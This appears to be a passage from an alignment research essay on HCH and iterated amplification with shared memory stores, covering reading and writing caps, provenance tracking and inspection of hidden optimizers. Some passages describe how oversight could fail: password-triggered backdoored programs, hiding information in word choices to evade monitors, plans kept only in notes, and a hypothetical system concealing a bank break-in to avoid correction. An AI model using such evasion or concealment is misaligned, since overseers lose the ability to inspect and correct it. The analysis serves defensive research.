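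Memory also has an advantage here. The *Guide* gives the example of perfect chess, which a large enough tree could play by searching every possible game but a distilled model could not. If the workers save their results, the model can look up some of what it couldn't work out in the time available, so less knowledge has to fit into its weights. But people can no longer judge the model's safety on its own, because the same model may be safe with one set of saved results and dangerous with another.

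### One worker who never leaves

A commenter under one of Christiano's posts raised a different objection, which applies even if no branches share anything. In strong HCH, a worker can consult the same sub-worker again. The commenter asked why a human overseer would still divide up a question once training had produced a model more capable than the overseer. The overseer could give the whole question to one copy of the model and keep asking it to continue until it had an answer.

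In weak HCH, the overseer gains nothing by passing the question on unchanged. They get back the answer the model would have given anyway, and a second copy has no memory of what the first one did. The overseer can only improve on the model by splitting the question or building on its answers. They could copy one worker's notes into the next question, but only as much as fits in a message. Once the same copy can continue where it left off, the overseer can also get a better answer by giving it more time, which is easier.

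The effect would go beyond the top of the tree. Iterated amplification builds one level per round, so the lower levels exist only because the model learned from an overseer who split questions in earlier rounds. If the overseer stops splitting questions, the next model and the one after it learn to imitate one agent thinking for a long time. The commenter wrote that this leaves each model overseeing the next, with the overseeing model allowed to think for much longer.

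The commenter allowed that such a scheme might also work, but it would need a new argument for its safety. According to the *Guide*, any version of amplification that doesn't rely on splitting questions would no longer imitate HCH in the limit, and would need "an entirely different argument" for why the training aims at the right thing.

The induction argument above assumes that each worker's step is small enough for a person to judge, but when one long-running worker does everything, the only step is the whole job. Everything this worker remembers counts as input, so under a two-word limit it would pass Christiano's unsafe level after four messages. Any change in its aims also lasts. Suppose each message has a one in 10,000 chance of giving a worker some bad aim. If a new worker handles each message, that aim disappears with the worker, but a single worker that handles 1,000 messages has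 a 9.5% chance of having a bad aim by the end.

A shared store leads to the same problem even if every worker is new. The overseer can tell one worker to start a project and save its notes, then tell the next to carry on from them, and so on. The notes can be far longer than any message, so together the workers may behave like a single agent whose memory is in the store.

The simplest remedy is to tell the overseer not to do this. The commenter thought that would turn strong HCH from a straightforward improvement into a range of choices that trade security for capability. The choices range from a worker who disappears after each answer to one who never leaves, and a designer could choose a point in between by limiting how often anyone may resume the same worker. The overseer may also have good practical reasons to split the work, for example because a hundred copies can finish it sooner than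 one, but such reasons may not hold for every task.

Ought's version of resumable workers is a little safer than the objection suggests. If the overseer notices that a worker has picked up a strange idea, they can use an old pointer to return to a version from before that happened. But an overseer who only ever says "continue" is in a poor position to notice.

### Sharing, persistence and mutability

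A designer who wants some of the benefits of memory could leave out the features that do the most damage. In the table, "persistence" means that the damage depends on something lasting over many steps or questions, well beyond the short time an entry must last for another worker to read it.

| Damage | What it depends on | A restriction that would not prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| An answer meant for one parent misleads another reader | Sharing | Making entries unchangeable |
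| Workers who vote all make the same mistake | Sharing | Letting nobody write to the store after it is set up |
| Separate rules combine to do harm | Sharing | Keeping each entry short |
| One worker's bad day affects later questions | Sharing and persistence | Making entries unchangeable |
| An attacker improves an entry over many questions | Sharing and persistence | Making entries unchangeable |
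| The store drifts away from the training data | Sharing and persistence | Making entries unchangeable |
| The overseer relies on one long-running worker | Persistence | Keeping its memory private |
| An entry changes after a worker has checked it | Sharing and mutability | Emptying the store after each question |
| Nobody can reconstruct what a worker read | Sharing and mutability | Emptying the store after each question |

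Making entries unchangeable would deal with only the last two kinds of damage. Emptying the store after each question would deal with more, including most of what an attacker gains by waiting, but it would throw away the accumulated knowledge that was Zhu's reason for having a shared memory. It might not prevent the overseer from relying on one long-running worker, since a single hard question could keep that worker busy for years.

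## Limits on what workers see

Christiano's main defence against attacks is low-bandwidth oversight, which relies on the fact that text a worker never reads cannot subvert it. Each worker is restricted to inputs from a set small enough for people to check nearly all of them for safety, and sees only pointers to anything larger.

Saunders contrasts this with high-bandwidth oversight, in which a person has 15 minutes to a day and can look at as much of the task as time allows. The two are easy to confuse because Christiano speaks of a human overseer in both cases. Saunders warns that someone might find the method plausible because they imagine a capable person reading the whole task, and then count Christiano's optimism as further support, even though that optimism is mostly about the version with tiny inputs.

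When workers see only tiny inputs, a lookup table could largely replace the human. If only 10⁸ inputs are possible, people could write down in advance what the human would do with each one, and the tree could use that list instead. At 30 seconds per input, this would take about 500 people one year. Saunders therefore argues that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could.

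### Reading a note one word at a time

Christiano's method for working under such a restriction is meta-execution. In an ordinary tree, a worker reads its question and decides what to do next, but in meta-execution another tree of workers makes that decision, treating the question as data to examine. As Ought describes it, these workers receive the task "What action should we take in context #1?", where #1 is a pointer to everything the original worker would have seen.

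Suppose a hospital uses a tree to manage its supplies, and the store contains the note "Cancel the oxygen order unless Maria objects." In Ought's illustration, a stored sentence is a pointer to its first word and a pointer to the rest, and each word is made of letters linked in the same way. To keep the example short, workers here open one word at a time, and a different worker takes each step.

| Step | What the worker reads | What the worker does |
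|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What should we do about note #1?" | Asks how #1 is put together |
| 2 | "How is #1 put together?" | Asks whether each word joins two parts of a sentence |
| 3 | "Cancel" | Answers no, as other workers do for "the", "oxygen" and "order" |
| 4 | "unless" | Answers that the part before it applies if the part after it is false |
| 5 | The answer about "unless" | Returns "Do #2 if #3 is false" |
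| 6 | "Do #2 if #3 is false" | Asks whether #3 is true |
| 7 | "Is #3 true?" | Asks others to find out what #3 is about and check it |

If the answer to step 7 is no, the next worker replies "Do #2". That worker decides what to do about the note without knowing that it mentions oxygen or Maria, and would have made the same decision if the note had said to close a window unless it was hot.

The system still has to turn "Do #2" into an action, such as typing a command, and nobody is allowed to read the whole command either. Christiano's solution is to ask for the first character, then for the first character of what remains, and so on. A character can be split up too, because computers store it as a number. Workers can ask whether the number is zero and whether it is even or odd, and the system then halves it, rounding down, and repeats the questions. The code for "C" is 67, which the system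 can recover from 15 answers.

An attacker who wants a particular worker to read a particular harmful text now has to predict how the workers will split up the note and what they will ask about the pieces.

Splitting text into words does not help if the danger is in the reasoning. Christiano considered arguments that would convince people whether or not the arguments were correct. Someone eventually has to evaluate such an argument, and he suggested doing this abstractly too, by asking whether conclusion #1 follows from premises #2 and #3 without viewing the contents of any of them. He thought people could find procedures at least slightly more abstract than consulting their intuition, and that experiments with humans could settle the question without waiting for powerful AI.

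Christiano also saw a way this could fail. An argument might convince a worker, a summary of that worker's evaluation might convince the next worker, and so on up through every level of abstraction. Further splitting would never expose such an argument. Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example, and he was not sure that such an argument should count as misleading. In a later note he still considered the basic approach plausible, but wrote that "meta-execution on its own can't work".

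### Four controls on reading

Meta-execution has no store that every worker can search. A designer who added one would need at least four controls to keep each worker's view small.

| Control | What already exists | What a shared store would need as well |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on each read | A fixed size for the visible part of a workspace | The same cap on every entry |
| A cap on everything one worker reads | A limited set of possible inputs | A count that includes reads from the store |
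| Access only to entries that the parent hands down | Workers who start with one message and follow its pointers | No searching, and no pointers from other workers |
| No memory of earlier reads | A new worker when a sub-answer comes back | A new worker after every read |

The middle column comes from Christiano and Ought. The last column extends their ideas to a kind of store that neither was designing.

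Christiano gives workers a budget of operations, which limits how much work the tree can do but not how much text one worker can take in. The first worker might get 10⁹ operations. Looking at a message or sending one uses one operation, and a worker who asks a sub-question has to give part of the remaining budget to whoever answers it. A worker could use the entire budget on reading, so the reading allowance would have to be separate and far smaller, and workers could not be free to trade it.

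The third control is stricter than meta-execution, where a reply can contain new pointers. A parent can still hand down an entry it has never opened, so the control limits who can reach an entry but doesn't check its contents. It also prevents a worker from finding a result that nobody above it knew about, which was what made Zhu's shared memory attractive.

A designer could put every entry back within reach of every branch by giving every worker a pointer to a catalogue. If each page of the catalogue offers ten choices, six pages lead to any of a million entries. Six workers could make one choice each, so no worker would read much. A bad entry could then spread as widely as before, though more slowly and in smaller pieces.

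The fourth control rules out resumable workers who remember earlier messages. When a worker is replaced, whatever they had in mind is lost. Ought accepts this loss as a drawback, but it would be useful under a reading cap. The worker who opens "oxygen" could write "a thing that someone can order", and the next worker would see only that. These notes must fit under the same cap, or a worker could copy the original text into them.

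Under these controls, opening every word of a 100,000-word manual would take 100,000 workers. Christiano would spread this work over several rounds of amplification. A group can split a thousand-word message into sentences and give each sentence to a member that is itself a group, which splits the sentence into words. Once a model has learned to imitate the smaller groups, it can take their place.

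### The impoverished overseer

People know many things that they can only use on a whole task. Someone who has read thousands of English phrases alongside their French translations can translate a new one, but may not know how they do it, and so cannot tell a group of workers how to do it one word at a time. The example comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the approach with Christiano.

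Christiano proposed splitting such tasks anyway and accepting worse results. Translations, for example, would get worse because no worker would see a whole sentence. After enough rounds, the system might have no knowledge of French and have to rely on advice such as "consult a dictionary". He called the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

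Christiano thought this limit might be acceptable if enough copies of the impoverished overseer, working together, could still become arbitrarily capable. The copies would lack some knowledge that individual people have, so they would also need a good policy for learning from outside sources, including human experts. The system could store what it learned in a persistent state. He acknowledged that the outside sources would bring their own risks, but hoped to separate those from the problem of training the workers.

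That state is a kind of persistent memory. A translator carries their knowledge of French in their head, but if no worker may hold that knowledge, the system has to store it outside them. Limiting workers to tiny views therefore makes a store more necessary and its contents more important to safety, because workers who know little have little to check an entry against.

Dai tested the idea with a 20-word sentence that begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". Christiano sketched a method in which workers try every way of cutting the sentence in two, ask for the most plausible meanings of each part, and then ask how plausible each combination is. If workers treated every part the same way, this would take 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion, questions about phrases. The sentence contains only 210 different phrases, so a cache would save nearly all of that work.

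In the sketch, the workers find the reading that some children from an undisciplined group could not sit still. Dai chose the sentence because it can also mean that the undisciplined children in general tended not to sit still. Christiano wrote that the workers would have to go a lot deeper to find this second meaning, and might need a very large search through examples of how people use such phrases. Many English speakers would see both readings easily.

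Christiano was more hopeful about images. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what an image contains. One debater might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then support this with a claim about the angle between two lines, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily. If so, small pieces of evidence can be enough for a judge to reach a correct conclusion about something they haven't seen, although the debaters in this game had seen the whole image and knew which details mattered.

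### Good intentions in small pieces

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai extended the translation example to the safety argument. To split up a request well, a worker has to understand what it means and what would actually help the user. Dai wrote that when he tries to be helpful, he builds a picture of the user from everything he knows, uses it to interpret the request, and looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values and keeps the user in control. He could not put much of this knowledge into explicit steps, so a worker who sees only small pieces might never get to use it.

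Dai expected the impoverished overseer to take requests too literally. It would often fail to notice that a request was ambiguous, because noticing this takes a good grasp of the language. For example, a system told to make money might break into a bank without being detected, unaware that its user would object.

The system could learn about people from outside sources, as Christiano had suggested for French, but Dai's post describes a dilemma. If the system learns from people by showing them large inputs, it may corrupt them and then learn their corrupted judgments. If it shows them only small inputs, it cannot draw on everything they know. Dai concluded that corrigibility could not be learned safely in any way that was clear to him.

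Christiano replied that the bank robbery would be a failure of competence, but that it would show a lack of corrigibility if the system hid the break-in because it expected the user to correct it. He thought a competent system would avoid such an obvious mistake, and that people could still steer the system back if it made this one. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that would introduce no incorrigible optimization as people combined more copies of it. The core would start out poor at modelling users and spotting ambiguity, and would improve as the number of copies grew.

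Dai later added a note saying he had used "corrigibility" differently from Christiano, who admitted that his own earlier writing had been unclear. Christiano called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work.

The distinction between trying to help and succeeding answers part of Dai's objection, since a worker who reads only "Cancel" can still sincerely try to help. But corrigibility also includes helping the user notice mistakes, and a worker can only help with mistakes it has some chance of recognising. Christiano's core would have to acquire the ability to recognise them before anyone relied on the tree for important decisions, and the discussion does not establish that it would.

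### Who writes the rules

If workers can't rely on much of their own judgment, they need instructions. Saunders describes three ways to picture HCH, which differ in where the judgment comes from.

The first is Mechanical Turk, named after Amazon's website for hiring people to do small online tasks. Bob receives a question of reasonable length, thinks briefly, asks other people sub-questions, and returns an answer. The case for safety is that Bob means well and reasons like a human, in ordinary language that others can monitor.

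In the Lookup Table, which has no Bob, Alice leads a team of AI safety researchers who write down 100 million questions that they believe cover all human reasoning. For each question, they list the sub-questions to ask and write simple code that combines the answers.

In the Overseer's Manual, Alice's team writes instructions for splitting up questions safely, and Bob studies and follows them while the team checks his work. Bob acts as a compressed version of a lookup table too large to write down. Saunders compares this to translation, where a person can learn to translate any ten-word English sentence into German even though nobody could list the translations of them all.

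Saunders considered the Mechanical Turk picture incomplete. He would find it hard to trust such a system to keep growing without handing control to some unsafe process, whether on purpose or by accident. In the other two pictures, the case for safety rests on Alice's team. A worker may have only a few minutes, but the team can study the problem for years, run experiments and perhaps prove some properties of the rules.

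One commenter objected that this gives up part of the approach's appeal. Daniel Dewey had compared it with research on mathematical theories of how an ideal agent should reason. He liked that Christiano's approach would learn to reason in ways people endorse, so researchers would not have to find and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning in advance. The commenter asked whether using a table or a manual would require them to do that after all.

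Saunders partly agreed, since Alice's team would need a way to correct every kind of mistake. But Bob could understand a question with a typing error that the table couldn't handle, although he would have few such chances to help if his inputs were tiny. The team could also add protection that a compact theory would lack, such as versions of each question with common typing errors, or a thousand sanity checks. Saunders thought this might be easier than the mathematical research, but still tricky.

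In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai asked why the algorithm shouldn't be written as a computer program if people act as "human transistors" who carry out mechanical steps. Christiano answered that people reading small inputs are still more flexible than hand-written code. More importantly, he added, the right algorithm might be exponentially slow, and training could turn it into something fast enough to compete with other AI.

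The designers have to know which ways of splitting a question are safe, because no worker sees enough to discover this while the tree is running. They don't have to know the answer to a question such as how to run a hospital, or even have a fast method for working it out. Christiano guessed that if amplification worked well, there was about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core of reasoning that people understood. Otherwise, it would use a messy one learned from humans, and the designers would have less basis for saying which questions it would split safely.

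### Protection and understanding

If one person had read the note about the oxygen order, they would probably have wondered whether patients needed the oxygen. In the table, nobody reads "Cancel" and "oxygen" together. Other workers could find out whether carrying out #2 would harm anyone, but only if somebody asked. Alice's manual could require this question before every action. If her team forgot to include it, no worker could correct the omission, because people usually notice such problems while reading about something else.

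Showing a worker more text makes the worker more likely to notice a problem, but it also gives an attacker more text to use against the worker. A commenter on Dai's post expected versions with large inputs to be competent, but feared that some input would turn them against the user. Versions with very small inputs might keep their good intentions but be too incompetent to leave the user in control. The commenter did not know whether any size in between would avoid both problems.

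The same difficulty affects answers. Christiano advised against asking for the fastest way to make the user some toast. A worker could instead ask for a fast way and its possible drawbacks. That answer is longer, so under a strict cap the worker might receive a plan with a pointer to the drawbacks. A worker in a hurry might never open the pointer, and one who did might have to be replaced before comparing the plan with its drawbacks.

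Limiting how much each worker reads cannot by itself rule out unaligned optimization in the tree. Workers who read one symbol at a time can still run any program, so a limit strict enough to prevent this would also keep the tree from doing useful work. Christiano's plan requires the impoverished overseer to remain universal, so its limit must be loose enough to allow harmful programs as well as helpful ones.

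Checking every permitted input would not show what the whole system will do. The universal machine that Schuurmans simulated with a language model has only 30 rules. Someone could check them all in an afternoon, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether the machine will run a harmful program, because the rules don't determine which program is on the tape. Similarly, all of Alice's 100 million entries could be sensible while the workers who follow them run a harmful search.

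A cap does block one way for such a search to begin, because small views will stop a proposal that can win approval only by showing an evaluator a page of persuasive text. But evaluators with small views may also find it harder to work out what a proposal does, so they could become harder to persuade and easier to deceive. The cap does even less to prevent a series of harmless questions from dropping the user's interests along the way, or a procedure from spreading because workers find it convenient to copy. Both can happen without any worker being subverted, and both are harder to spot when workers see one word at a time.

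## Limits on what workers write, and inspection of the store

A cap on how much workers read does not stop them from reading a wrong figure that fits within the cap. Designers can also restrict who writes to the store and whether anyone may change an entry afterwards. These rules affect how far a mistake spreads and how well workers can inspect a computation later, since they can only examine what the store has kept.

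### Six rules for writing

The table lists the rules from strictest to loosest. The second column shows which parts of the safety lost through shared memory each rule restores.

| Rule | What it restores | What it costs | Can the tree run any program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No store | The induction from good sub-answers to good answers | Workers repeat an enormous amount of work | Not if questions have limited length |
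| Unchangeable data, reached only through pointers that a worker was given | A worker's simple duty to its parent | Nobody can look up a result that no one handed them | Yes |
| An append-only log with authors and versions | A history of who wrote what | A bad entry can mislead any reader | Yes |
| Single-use pointers to things that change | A clear order of events | Workers have to wait for each other | Yes |
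| Edits that mark dependent work as stale | The chance to correct an answer after others have used it | Repeated reviews, and a record of what depends on what | Yes |
| Free editing with review | Protection from errors that reviewers notice | Everything that reviewers miss | Yes |

Only the first rule limits what the tree can compute in principle, since pointers to unchangeable data already let workers run any program. They could imitate a Turing machine or a textbook evaluator for the programming language Scheme, which is a short program that runs other Scheme programs. Ought expects the evaluator to be straightforward to imitate if it leaves out definitions and assignments. Relaxing the second rule may therefore speed up the work or give workers contact with a changing world, but it doesn't allow new computations. By the same reasoning, none of the last five rules can stop workers from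 running a harmful program.

A store can keep its data unchangeable without copying everything for each change. Suppose a million entries sit at the ends of a branching index 20 levels deep. To change one entry, a worker writes a new version of it and of the 20 index records above it, and the old and new stores share everything else. If two branches of the worker tree each make a change, they produce two new versions of the store. Their common ancestor gets a pointer to each and has to decide how to combine them, so it has a chance to notice a conflict. It wouldn't have that chance if both branches wrote to the same page.

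An append-only log gives this up, because any worker can read any entry, but it keeps the full history. The agent system in *L3M* (2026) uses such a log as its only memory of past sessions. Each record is numbered and timestamped, and a fixed procedure computes the language model's input from the log alone. Anyone with the log can therefore reconstruct that input at any step. In a tree with such a log, someone tracing a mistake could tell whether worker 2 had read 15,057 or 15,000.

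It matters who wrote each entry, too. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, when plain-text notes lose their sources, agents misattribute facts and give them authority they lack. MemClaw, a memory service for groups of agents, avoids this by recording the writer, source and derivation of every entry. In a test of the live service, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 2026) reconstructed all 50 test chains, each four derivations deep, with the correct writer at every step.

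A history also lets people restore an earlier version of the store. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) combines a log with a snapshot of the agent's whole memory after every write, and restores an earlier snapshot when a user asks to undo something. This removes a bad entry and whatever the agent built on it, but also everything good the agent has learned since. When the request was in ordinary language, the system's first choice of snapshot was correct only 20.5% of the time on one benchmark and 33.4% on another.

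Ought's single-use pointer is for things that change, such as a computer that workers share. The pointer has to travel through the tree, so access to the computer passes between parents and children like any other message, but the files saved on it do not. Only one worker can use the computer at a time, so a thousand workers who each need it for 15 minutes take 250 hours, and a worker who never hands the pointer back locks out the rest.

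The alternative is to rerun only the parts of the computation that each new observation affects. Ought suggests that this might amount to a programming technique called self-adjusting computation.

Since the 1970s, AI researchers have used a form of stale marking in truth-maintenance systems, which record the reasons for a belief and withdraw it when a reason fails. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the notes of language-model agents. Its system marks outdated notes and deletes nothing. If a hotel sells out, for example, the system marks the note about free rooms as superseded, marks a claim based on that note as needing verification, and keeps a plan based on the claim only as history. PACMI correctly answered all the test questions about the past, while a rival method that had a model rewrite old notes in place answered only 42% correctly. But the researchers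 supplied the links between notes by hand, and they leave open how a system could find them in ordinary text.

Programmers use stale marking to rebuild software after changing part of its source code. *MemShift* (2026) points out that it works well there because rebuilding from the same inputs always gives the same result. Workers are less predictable. Suppose a worker reviewing a stale workspace changes its answer without good reason 5% of the time, and ten other workspaces use each answer. Each review then causes half a further review on average, so one necessary review becomes about two in total. If 30 workspaces use each answer, each review causes one and a half more on average, and the reviews multiply until they have reached everything that depends on the first answer.

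One way to contain this is to take everything derived from a bad entry out of use until it can be repaired, as the system in *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does. The system puts an item back only when a repaired version has passed a test and everything the repair relied on is back in use. Agents then never act on invalid material, as long as the record of what influenced what is complete. But much of the memory stays out of use. On a benchmark of tool use, the system restored 45% of the items it had considered repairable when an entry was corrected, and 22% when one was deleted. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) also warns that strict validation can hold back useful updates whose support nobody has certified yet.

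The loosest rule lets workers edit anything but requires a check on each change. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a gate that every change must pass before it reaches an agent's memory. Such gates can block corrections, because a correction is often a near-duplicate of the entry it corrects. For example, "3 × 5019 = 15,057" differs from worker 5's mistake by one digit. MemClaw rejects new entries that look like near-duplicates of old ones, and Margalit and colleagues found that it could reject a contradicting entry this way before its contradiction detector had checked it.

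Reviewers may also share the writer's mistake if they read the same store. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), an agent working from a store that contained a revoked policy chose the unsafe action in about 44% of 810 runs, and so did the agent that reviewed its work. Neither chose it once the system hid revoked entries from both. Without such a filter, a reviewer needs a source of information that the writer did not use.

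### One wrong fact in two stores

Suppose the hospital's store correctly states that an oxygen cylinder lasts 8 hours. A worker misreads a delivery note and enters 12 hours instead. Ward 1 has six patients who need oxygen day and night, ward 2 has four, and a new ward will have five. Over the next day, other workers add entries #5 to #9.

| Entry | What it says | Based on | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
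| #4 | A cylinder lasts 12 hours | The delivery note | 8 |
| #5 | Ward 1 needs 12 cylinders a day | #4 | 18 |
| #6 | Ward 2 needs 8 cylinders a day | #4 | 12 |
| #7 | Order 20 cylinders a day | #5 and #6 | 30 |
| #8 | Allow 2 cylinders per patient per day | #4 | 3 |
| #9 | The new ward needs 10 cylinders a day | #8 | 15 |

Under free editing, the first worker overwrites the 8 on a shared page with 12, and the others don't record what they used. The next morning, somebody notices the mistake and changes the 12 back to 8, but the other five entries are still wrong, and nobody knows who read the page in the meantime. If the store keeps old versions of the page, people can find out when the mistake began and recheck everything written since. That could be thousands of entries, most of them unrelated to oxygen. A search for entries that mention how long a cylinder lasts would miss all five.

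The damage can also keep growing after the correction, because workers who find #8 will go on using it, without any of them having to be careless or malicious. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes a store that became 99% false even though the agent wrote every false record after the first step in good faith, based on what it had read.

If entries cannot be changed and the store records where each one came from (its provenance), the first worker's mistake becomes a new entry, #4, with their name and a link to the delivery note. Workers who hold a pointer to the older entry still read 8 hours. When somebody discovers the mistake, the system follows the links from #4 to #5, #6 and #8, and from there to #7 and #9. Workers redo five short calculations and can leave everything else alone. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a similar method, which traces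 a faulty memory back to the step that produced it and then forward along recorded dependencies, so an entry does not come under suspicion just because it is more recent.

Because entries can't be changed, a worker who already holds a pointer to #9 will still read that the new ward needs 10 cylinders. The worker can't be expected to catch the problem, since #9 doesn't include how long a cylinder lasts. The system therefore needs a separate list of withdrawn entries, which it must check whenever someone opens a pointer.

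Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* that if two stores differ only in a record the reader doesn't see, the reader will make the same decision in both, and in one of them it will be wrong. Their remedy, a system called Tether, stores each check result with the items it relied on. When an agent retrieves a result, Tether searches the whole store for failures among those items and presents the result as unsettled if it finds one. The researchers tested Tether with agents deciding whether to publish items such as software and datasets. With ordinary memory, the agents published 62% of the items whose support had failed elsewhere. With Tether, they published 0.3% and needed 37% fewer checks than agents that verified everything.

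These results depend on recording the links. When the test histories had the dependencies and the check results in different sessions, the rate rose from 0.3% to between 9% and 22%. People and models often leave links out. A worker might write #9 without mentioning #8. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), tracing the recorded sources of what Llama models wrote to a shared memory missed 1,524 false assertions, because a claim can repeat a falsehood without a record of its source.

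A tree has an advantage over ordinary agents here because a worker sees only its messages and the pointers it opens, apart from what it already knew, so the system can record all its inputs automatically. This list will be too long, because a worker may open ten entries and use one. *TRACE* (2026) offers a way to shorten such lists. Its system first flags every entry that new information might invalidate, then checks each one. For instance, a later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate a travel plan, but a change of destination may.

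Neither store can undo an order that has already been placed. If the hospital has been ordering 20 cylinders a day, it is 10 short every day until somebody orders more. Provenance is therefore worth checking before acting as well as after discovering a mistake. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines an unaltered log with marks on everything that derives from a bad source. It also gives each entry a trust score based on its origins, and requires a score of 0.30 for answering a question but 0.85 for a high-risk action. Entry #9 might then be good enough to answer a nurse's question but not to place an order. The system handled 95% of 2,700 synthetic tasks acceptably but chose exactly the right response in only 73%. The gap is partly because stopping an unsafe action in the wrong way still counted as acceptable.

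### Turning the computation into data

Provenance helps once somebody has found a mistake, but an unintended optimizer would be harder to find than a wrong figure, because every entry it relied on might be correct.

Ought proposes a command called "reflect" for such problems. It turns the whole tree of workspaces into a data structure and gives the worker a pointer to it. The worker can then ask others about the computation, just as it could ask them about a book. To check whether any worker in the tree pursued an aim that the worker above it didn't ask for, one worker can compare the top question with its sub-questions and pass on a pointer to each branch for others to examine in the same way.

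If the data also covers the workers above, reflection can replace some messages. In Ought's example, a worker doesn't know which unit of measurement would be most useful to its parent. Instead of asking, it can start a sub-computation that looks at what the workers above are trying to do.

How well inspection works depends on the rules for writing. When data can't be changed, a snapshot of the computation is just a pointer, and it stays the same throughout the inspection. If workers can edit data freely, the system has to copy everything first, or the inspectors may approve one version while other workers are already running the next. A persuasive entry could subvert inspectors like any other reader, so they would need the same caps on what they see.

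Checking workspaces one at a time can still miss harm that comes from a combination, such as the three sensible rules that together let a nightly import delete records. A store of 1,000 rules contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Provenance reduces the work because inspectors can start with rules that some computation has used together, but it won't reveal a dangerous combination that no computation has used yet.

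### Taking a hidden optimizer apart

Christiano's hope that workers could find a hidden optimizer by examining its reasoning rests on an induction on how difficult a search is:

1. Workers can do the easiest searches safely, because they understand every step.
2. Suppose they can safely do all searches up to some level of difficulty, and a harder search then turns up a program that may contain an optimizer.
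3. To check the program, workers have to follow its reasoning. This requires only the kinds of search that the program itself runs to make sense of the world, which are easier than the search that found it.
4. Workers can do those easier searches safely, so they can check the program. The harder search is then safe too, and the argument repeats at the next level.

For example, a search through a trillion ways of ordering supplies might find one that contains a small planner, which evaluates a thousand possible orders each day. Workers could not check all trillion candidates closely, but they could go through the thousand orders and ask why the planner chose the one it did.

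The third step is doubtful, because a program can be much easier to run than to understand. Suppose a program behaves well until it receives a certain password, and stores only a scrambled version of that password, as many websites do. It can test an input in an instant, but finding the password could take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any search the program runs. Inspectors might still reject the program for waiting for a password at all, but they would have to recognise what that part of the program was for.

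Christiano also made the argument conditional on workers being able to divide up the work of understanding the optimizer. Ought describes why this may be a bootstrapping problem, in which workers need the ability before they can acquire it. Understanding a large computation when no worker sees much of it is probably hard for the same reasons that any complex problem is hard to solve in small pieces. If the tree could do it, workers could use this ability to find and fix whatever stops them from solving other hard problems.

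The induction might solve this problem, since it starts with computations small enough for one worker to read and lets workers improve from there. It works only if their ability to inspect computations grows at least as fast as the computations do. Neither Ought nor Christiano has shown that it would grow that fast.

Wei Dai raised a related objection about training. Christiano wanted guarantees that each trained system performs well on average and never engages in optimization that resists correction. Dai pointed out that neither guarantee means the system can detect such optimization in another system. A system that performs well on average may miss rare kinds of it, and one that never engages in it may still fail to recognize it in others.

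Dai therefore asked for a third guarantee, that the overseers can detect any violation of the second guarantee in every system that later rounds of training produce. The overseers must also be able to detect violations of the third guarantee itself. Otherwise, a successor that was harmless but bad at inspecting other systems could let a harmful one through in the next round.

For a tree with a shared store, the guarantee would also have to cover the store's entries. Inspectors would need to catch harmful programs, and also entries such as an instruction to stop inspecting delivery records, which does no damage until a bad record arrives. Good average performance would not be enough either. If searches turn up 5,000 harmful programs and inspectors catch 999 in every 1,000, about five get into the store, where any worker could run them.

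Inspection also depends on whether people can read the store's contents. Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discussed this in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. He said that models kept long-term information outside their weights by writing and reading text, which people could supervise directly. He found it easier to worry about a case in which training shaped the memory along with the model. What the model stored might then be as incomprehensible as the numbers in the middle layers of a neural network.

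Alfour thought it could happen without such training. A system might store information in one feature of its surroundings during training and switch to a better one after deployment, perhaps without people or the system itself noticing. Christiano asked for a concrete example because he did not see how this would happen.

In *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, the two agree that a model with a workspace as simple as pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that differ from what happens inside the model. Christiano says such a model could in principle disempower everyone "without having any kind of internal representation of that fact". Tools that examine only the model's internals might then find nothing wrong, because the plan would exist only in the notes and in how the model used them. This makes inspecting the store more important but also harder, since inspectors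 would have to understand the notes together with the model's use of them.

Developers could require workers to write in plain English. That would make each entry readable, but not necessarily the computation it belongs to, since the two instructions for adding one to a binary number are also in plain English. Ordinary text can also carry information that readers don't notice. If each of 1,000 entries could say either "big" or "large", the choice of words could store 1,000 bits, the length assumed earlier for the shortest harmful optimizer. Honest people would have no reason to use such a code, but models might learn one if it improved their scores in training. A separate worker could break the code by rephrasing every entry before it went into the store, but the store would then no longer contain the author's exact words.

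## Evidence from people and language-model agents that share notes

Nobody has built HCH, with or without a shared store, so no experiment can show directly whether it would be safe. Existing experiments can test three smaller claims that the arguments rely on: workers with only a few minutes each can build on one another's notes, keeping workers apart limits the effect of a mistake or a misleading hint, and a shared store lets errors and bad instructions persist.

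### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay in which programmers took turns at the same problem. Goldhaber and Evans describe it in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. A new player, who had seen none of the earlier work, then took over. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both a mathematical idea and a working program. One simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

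The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. A player working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone, but they did not compare the two rigorously. The players spread their time unevenly, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Ought (2018) adds that some of the players could not have solved the problems alone either.

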